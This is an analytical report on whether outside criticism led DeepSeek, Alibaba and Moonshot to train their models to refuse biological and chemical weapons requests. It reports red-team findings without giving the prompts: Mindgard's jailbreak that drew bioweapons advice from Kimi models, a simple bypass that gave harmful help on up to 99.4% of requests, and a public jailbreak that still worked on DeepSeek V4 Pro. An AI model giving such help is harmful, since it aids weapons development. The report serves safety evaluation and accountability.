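For the Summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They gave both DeepSeek and Alibaba an F for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests, trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, and testing by outsiders before release. Overall, Alibaba received a D− and DeepSeek an F. Neither company had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities would trigger which precautions. Neither answered the index's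 survey, which covered safety practices that companies had not made public.

The French developer Mistral also received an F for risk assessment and had the lowest overall score. The index relies mostly on public documents, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can be hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The grades therefore don't rule out that DeepSeek or Alibaba tested its models for biological or chemical risks and kept the results private.

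Moonshot is not among the nine companies in the Summer 2026 index. Selection was based partly on companies' places on a public leaderboard in April and partly on region and continued investment. Moonshot therefore has no grade to compare with those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, even though Kimi K3 performed about as well as their newest models on several biology tests.

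## Did outside criticism lead to more safety training?

Outside pressure led DeepSeek to publish more about R1's safety. There is much less evidence that it led DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot to train their models to refuse more requests about biological or chemical weapons. The one well-documented change Moonshot has made to its training to reduce a danger was aimed at hacking.

### What would count as evidence?

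Critics have been objecting since early 2025, so any improvement since then came after criticism, whatever caused it. Four things would make a stronger case:

- **A statement.** The developer explains that it changed its training because of what outsiders found.
- **A matching change.** The new model refuses more of the requests that critics complained about, such as technical questions about pathogens.
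- **Suitable timing.** The developer had enough time after the criticism to retrain the model, and its next releases kept the improvement.
- **No better explanation.** Domestic rules, refusals copied from other models, or customers' demands would not have produced the same change anyway.

How much a company publishes about safety is an unreliable measure of how much safety training it does. It can release new test results for an old model without changing the model, or retrain a model without disclosing it.

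The early critics singled out DeepSeek, so if their criticism was a major cause of refusals, DeepSeek's refusals should have risen unusually fast. In BioTIER, they rose far less between generations than Google's did. This doesn't rule out an effect on DeepSeek, because Google had its own reasons to add safeguards, but refusals were also rising at companies that this criticism did not target.

### What Nature's referees asked of DeepSeek

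DeepSeek's clearest response to outsiders came during the review of its R1 paper for *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, after comments from the referees, the team added details about R1's training data and safety and toned down language that described the model as if it were a person. According to a summary on the research forum cdmHUB, reviewers pushed DeepSeek to include more on safety testing and on how it kept test questions out of the training data.

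DeepSeek's response to the referees meets most of the conditions for cause and effect. The referees asked for something specific, and DeepSeek supplied it. The January 2025 paper had one passage on safety training and no safety benchmarks, while the September version came with a full safety report. DeepSeek's self-published reports on V3.2 and V4 had nothing similar, so the referees are a better explanation than a general change in company policy.

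The referees could change the paper but not the weights that DeepSeek had released in January. The testing could have led to better training for later models, but V3.2, released less than three months after the report, still refused almost nothing in RefusalBench.

Several observers welcomed the disclosure. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, called the review "a very welcome precedent" and said it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks without such openness. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called the disclosure a significant shift toward transparency in an industry where Chinese companies had been less open than American ones.

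*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* that lists limited safety evaluations among the study's weaknesses. The criticism is fair for biology and chemistry, since DeepSeek's own test questions had no category for biological or chemical weapons.

According to tech360.tv, the commentator Fang Liang thought the recognition might encourage other Chinese companies to disclose more, if they wanted to publish in leading journals. DeepSeek's next two reports suggest that this condition matters. DeepSeek published them on its own site, where nobody could require safety results before publication, as a journal can.

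### DeepSeek's other responses

DeepSeek also came close to replying to its critics in the *Nature* paper. It acknowledged that R1 was relatively unsafe without outside controls and advised companies hosting the model to add a filter. Such a filter is part of the hosting service and doesn't change the model's weights.

DeepSeek may also have tested its models privately. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had evaluated frontier risks (severe dangers from the most advanced models). DeepSeek did not publish the results, and attempts to get a comment from the company failed. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Quietly Tests Safeguards Against AI Self-Replication* adds that the checks focused on self-replication and cyberattacks.

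If the report is accurate, DeepSeek paid more attention to severe risks than its publications suggest. But the report is weak evidence of biological and chemical safety training, because neither field was a reported focus of the evaluation, and finding a danger doesn't show that a company trained its models to avoid it. The evaluation also can't be matched to any release, because its timing and scope are unknown.

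DeepSeek's releases fit poorly with the idea that outside criticism led to more safety training. R1-0528 came out less than four months after Amodei's interview, and NIST later called it the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested. That could be a small sign of a response. But V3.1, released in August 2025, had the lowest refusal rate in BioTIER, and V3.2 did no better than R1 on RefusalBench's control prompts. If the criticism led to more safety training for R1-0528, little of the effect carried over to the next models.

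V4 Pro is the first DeepSeek model with a clear rise in biology refusals. Its preview came 14 months after Amodei's interview and almost seven months after CAISI's report. That was enough time for DeepSeek to respond to the criticism, but also for many other influences to affect the model. Struppek and colleagues also found that a public jailbreak for V3.2 worked unmodified on V4 Pro, so DeepSeek had not fixed it.

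That failure is evidence against the idea that DeepSeek closely follows outside reports of weaknesses and fixes them. But V4 Pro refused every direct request in the same test, so the company may have done safety training on plain requests and paid little attention to jailbreaks.

### Moonshot's reply to Mindgard

In July 2026 Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, used a jailbreak to get advice on making biological weapons from Kimi K2.6 and a model called K3 Swarm. Mindgard says it emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, but that Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment in September (bdnews24.com, *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, 2026, drawing on the BBC's reporting).

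The first email arrived the day Moonshot released K3's weights, too late to affect them. Moonshot has since begun an internal review and discussed the findings with Mindgard. It told the BBC that it welcomed outside input "as a key pillar for building better and safer AI", according to Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026).

Moonshot also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. This is compatible with Mindgard's finding, which involved a jailbreak. But outsiders can't tell how much safety training the refusals reflect without knowing the rate and the test questions.

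According to Mindgard, Moonshot did not respond to two private messages but did respond to publicity. So far, the only known responses are talks and a review, neither of which is a change in training.

Moonshot launched its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October, less than four weeks after the BBC story. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% with a simple bypass.

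The low figure for direct requests is consistent with Moonshot's claim of a high refusal rate. To show that Mindgard's report caused the low figure, testers would need to send the same requests to K2.6 and K3 and find that those models refused fewer of them. The high figure for the bypass shows that whatever Moonshot changed did not solve the general problem Mindgard raised, even if it stopped the particular jailbreak Mindgard used.

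### Moonshot's cuts to hacking skills

K3.1 Pro did come with a documented safety change. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the material and reinforcement-learning tasks used to develop the model, but kept general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company did this because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

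Moonshot also measured the effect of the cuts with an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. The released model failed twice as often but could still do most of the tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that each model had three attempts per task, and that the released model was still substantially better at these tasks than K3.

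Removing training data aims to limit the capabilities a model develops, while training it to refuse can block users' access to capabilities it already has. The difference matters for open-weight models because someone who strips out the refusals does not automatically restore the missing capabilities.

Outside criticism could have contributed to the change. UK AISI and CAISI had published their assessment of K3's hacking ability three months earlier, and Mindgard had warned that a compromised K2.6 might become a base for cyberattacks. But Moonshot attributed the change to how its model compared with the most capable ones, and it credited no critic in the statement AsiaOne quotes.

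Chinese regulation is another possible cause. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. The published draft is unlikely to have prompted the work, because a week is probably too short to remove the data, train the model and compare it with another version. But Moonshot could have known earlier what regulators were planning.

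Maier's summary of the announcement describes no similar step for biology or chemistry. The change still matters for those subjects because it shows that Moonshot is willing to give up some capability in an open-weight model to reduce misuse, and to publish how much it gave up. Moonshot could run the same experiment with data on dangerous pathogens. K3.1 Pro would also be a convenient model for studying such changes, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training.

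### Chinese rules and commitments

The Chinese government has more power over these companies than foreign critics do, but its rules on generative AI have mostly concerned harms other than biological and chemical weapons. China Unicom based its test of R1 and V3 on a government safety standard, and none of the test's categories covered these weapons. The final versions of China's first national standards on AI security, published in 2025, still focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

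The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, described the same priorities in a November 2025 report. It found that Chinese safety tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* called it surprising that the 58-page report did not discuss CBRN risks, given that CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

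These priorities could help explain why R1's safety training made it refuse some factual questions in Chinese but few questions about weapons. Training a model mainly to satisfy domestic content rules would produce roughly this result.

Chinese bodies have criticized these companies, as have American rivals and government agencies. Alongside its report, CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt-based attacks. The tests concerned cyber misuse, so they gave the companies little reason to add biological or chemical safety training.

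In December 2024, before R1 came out, Chinese AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments, with DeepSeek and Alibaba commonly reported among the signatories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers such commitments, along with plans to include frontier risks in technical standards. The commitments predate the criticism, so they could have led to later safety work even without it. They had no visible effect on V3.1's biology refusals eight months later.

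Official attention to severe risks grew during 2025. In September, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) interprets the framework as showing growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of control over AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a way for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws.

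Two months later, in a white paper on arms control, the government called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI thought the paper was the first document released directly by the central government to highlight this danger. The paper's section on biology did not mention AI. Concordia AI suggests the government may have emphasized chemical risks to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that it had recently co-hosted. Other Chinese government bodies had already referred to biological and nuclear risks from AI.

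None of this amounted to a clear legal duty to refuse dangerous biology or chemistry requests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that a new AI clause in China's Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements, and that official guidelines on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

The timing still makes domestic policy a plausible cause of the 2026 gains. Qwen3.5 and the V4 Pro preview came out five and seven months after the framework, and both refused more biology requests than the same companies' older models that SecureBio tested. V3.2 was released less than three months after the framework and showed no such increase, but DeepSeek may have settled most of the model's training before the framework came out. No developer's account connects the gains to the framework, so timing is the only evidence for this explanation, as it is for foreign criticism.

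More recent policy came too late to explain these changes. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks from AI, and covered version 3.0 of the framework later that month. Any effect on training would appear only in the newest or future releases.

### Could the refusals come from American models?

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's replies, can pass on refusals along with skills. If the developer leaves refusals in the training data, the new model learns to decline similar requests, so its refusal rate can rise without any decision to improve safety. If the developer removes the refusals first, the new model would gain the skills without learning to refuse.

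A model can learn some refusals by accident, from other models' answers on the web. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that some web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of the main training run. Copied refusals can't have had much effect on biology, though, because V3.1, a later model in the same series, answered nearly all of SecureBio's dangerous prompts.

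In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to develop Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable 5's outputs, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible.

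Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation on X. He noted that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the post and experts who called the accusations political and reckless. Xian's post isn't a formal company statement. The short interval is a good argument that Moonshot didn't do all of K3's training on Fable 5's outputs, but it doesn't rule out a brief final stage of such training, or distillation from earlier Claude models.

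The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's weak hacking results. On one test of exploit development, K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so training data collected from Claude would contain few answers to them. K3 could therefore match Claude on ordinary programming but lag on exploits.

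Biology can help test this idea because Anthropic's safeguards are also strict there. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's pathogen test. If K3 had learned its biology mainly from Claude, it should be weak on that test, but it scored 60.0%, about twice the expert reference score. Most of its knowledge of pathogens must have come from elsewhere, which is unsurprising for a model trained on a huge amount of text.

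K3 is also much less cautious than Claude. It answered at least 64% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts in Reflection AI's run, while the Claude models that SecureBio tested were among the most cautious, with refusal rates around 95%. According to The Decoder, K3 also helped with cyberattacks without resistance. So even if the accusation is true, distillation passed on little of Claude's behavior in these areas. It could still explain a small rise in refusals, such as the one from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6, but so could several other causes.

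### Customers' demands

Businesses that build products on these models may want the models to refuse dangerous requests, because a harmful answer could embarrass the business or expose it to lawsuits. They may also dislike refusals of harmless requests, which make a product less useful. In November 2026, DeepSeek began offering outside developers an optional stricter safety check, which suits both preferences because each customer can choose how much to block. But the check is a filter the provider applies, so it wouldn't explain a change in a model's weights.

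The early complaints do not seem to have driven users away, which suggests that DeepSeek could ignore them without losing popularity. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, while critics were attacking R1's safety. The figure is weak evidence about large customers, because companies that pay for a service may want different things from people who download free weights.

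### Do Chinese developers neglect these risks?

The argument that they do has come mostly from Western evaluators and competitors, including Amodei, FAR.AI and the experts who gave DeepSeek and Alibaba an F for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index.

Researchers who follow Chinese policy give a more favorable picture. Experts in China have called for stronger action, in addition to the concerns that Sheehan and Singer found in the 2025 framework. Concordia AI describes an essay in which Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned that models with their safety training removed could make it easier to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological materials. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's AI regulator organizes, proposed joint restrictions on AI in sensitive areas related to CBRN weapons. Concordia AI cautioned that experts,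 not top political leaders, were still driving this discussion.

These two views are partly about different things, since a government can take a danger seriously before companies act on it. The test results support the charge of neglect for DeepSeek's 2025 releases, regardless of what the company evaluated in private. The charge is less convincing for 2026, because refusals rose in V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 and Moonshot reduced its model's hacking skills.

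Chang and Hsiao report that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. Poor grades based on public documents may therefore overstate how much the companies neglect safety, but the secrecy would also make it harder for a company to show that it had responded to criticism.

### Verdict for each company

**DeepSeek.** There is strong evidence that *Nature*'s referees caused DeepSeek to disclose more, but the evidence that outside criticism led to more safety training is weak. V3.1 and V3.2 are evidence against any quick effect. V4 Pro's higher refusal rate could be a delayed response to the critics, but it could also have come from domestic policy, the model's reasoning setting, or a decision that DeepSeek has not explained.

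**Moonshot.** There is moderate evidence that outside attention influenced how Moonshot communicates, since Mindgard says the company replied only after the BBC got involved. The evidence that it influenced biology and chemistry training is very weak. The evaluation of K2.5 by Yong and colleagues was published in April 2026, the month K2.6 came out, and Mindgard's tests came three months later, so neither is likely to explain K2.6's slightly higher refusal rate. The cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills are more likely to have been a response to outsiders, but Moonshot gave a different reason for them.

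The case that outside criticism led to more safety training is weakest for Alibaba. Early critics mostly named DeepSeek, and Qwen's biology refusals stopped rising after Qwen3.5 even though outside scrutiny of Chinese models continued. The earlier rise could have come from the difference in size between the two Qwen models or from domestic policy. Alibaba's release of Qwen3Guard shows that it was working on safety in 2025, but the filter lacks the separate category for biological or chemical weapons that one might expect if Alibaba had built it to answer complaints about them.
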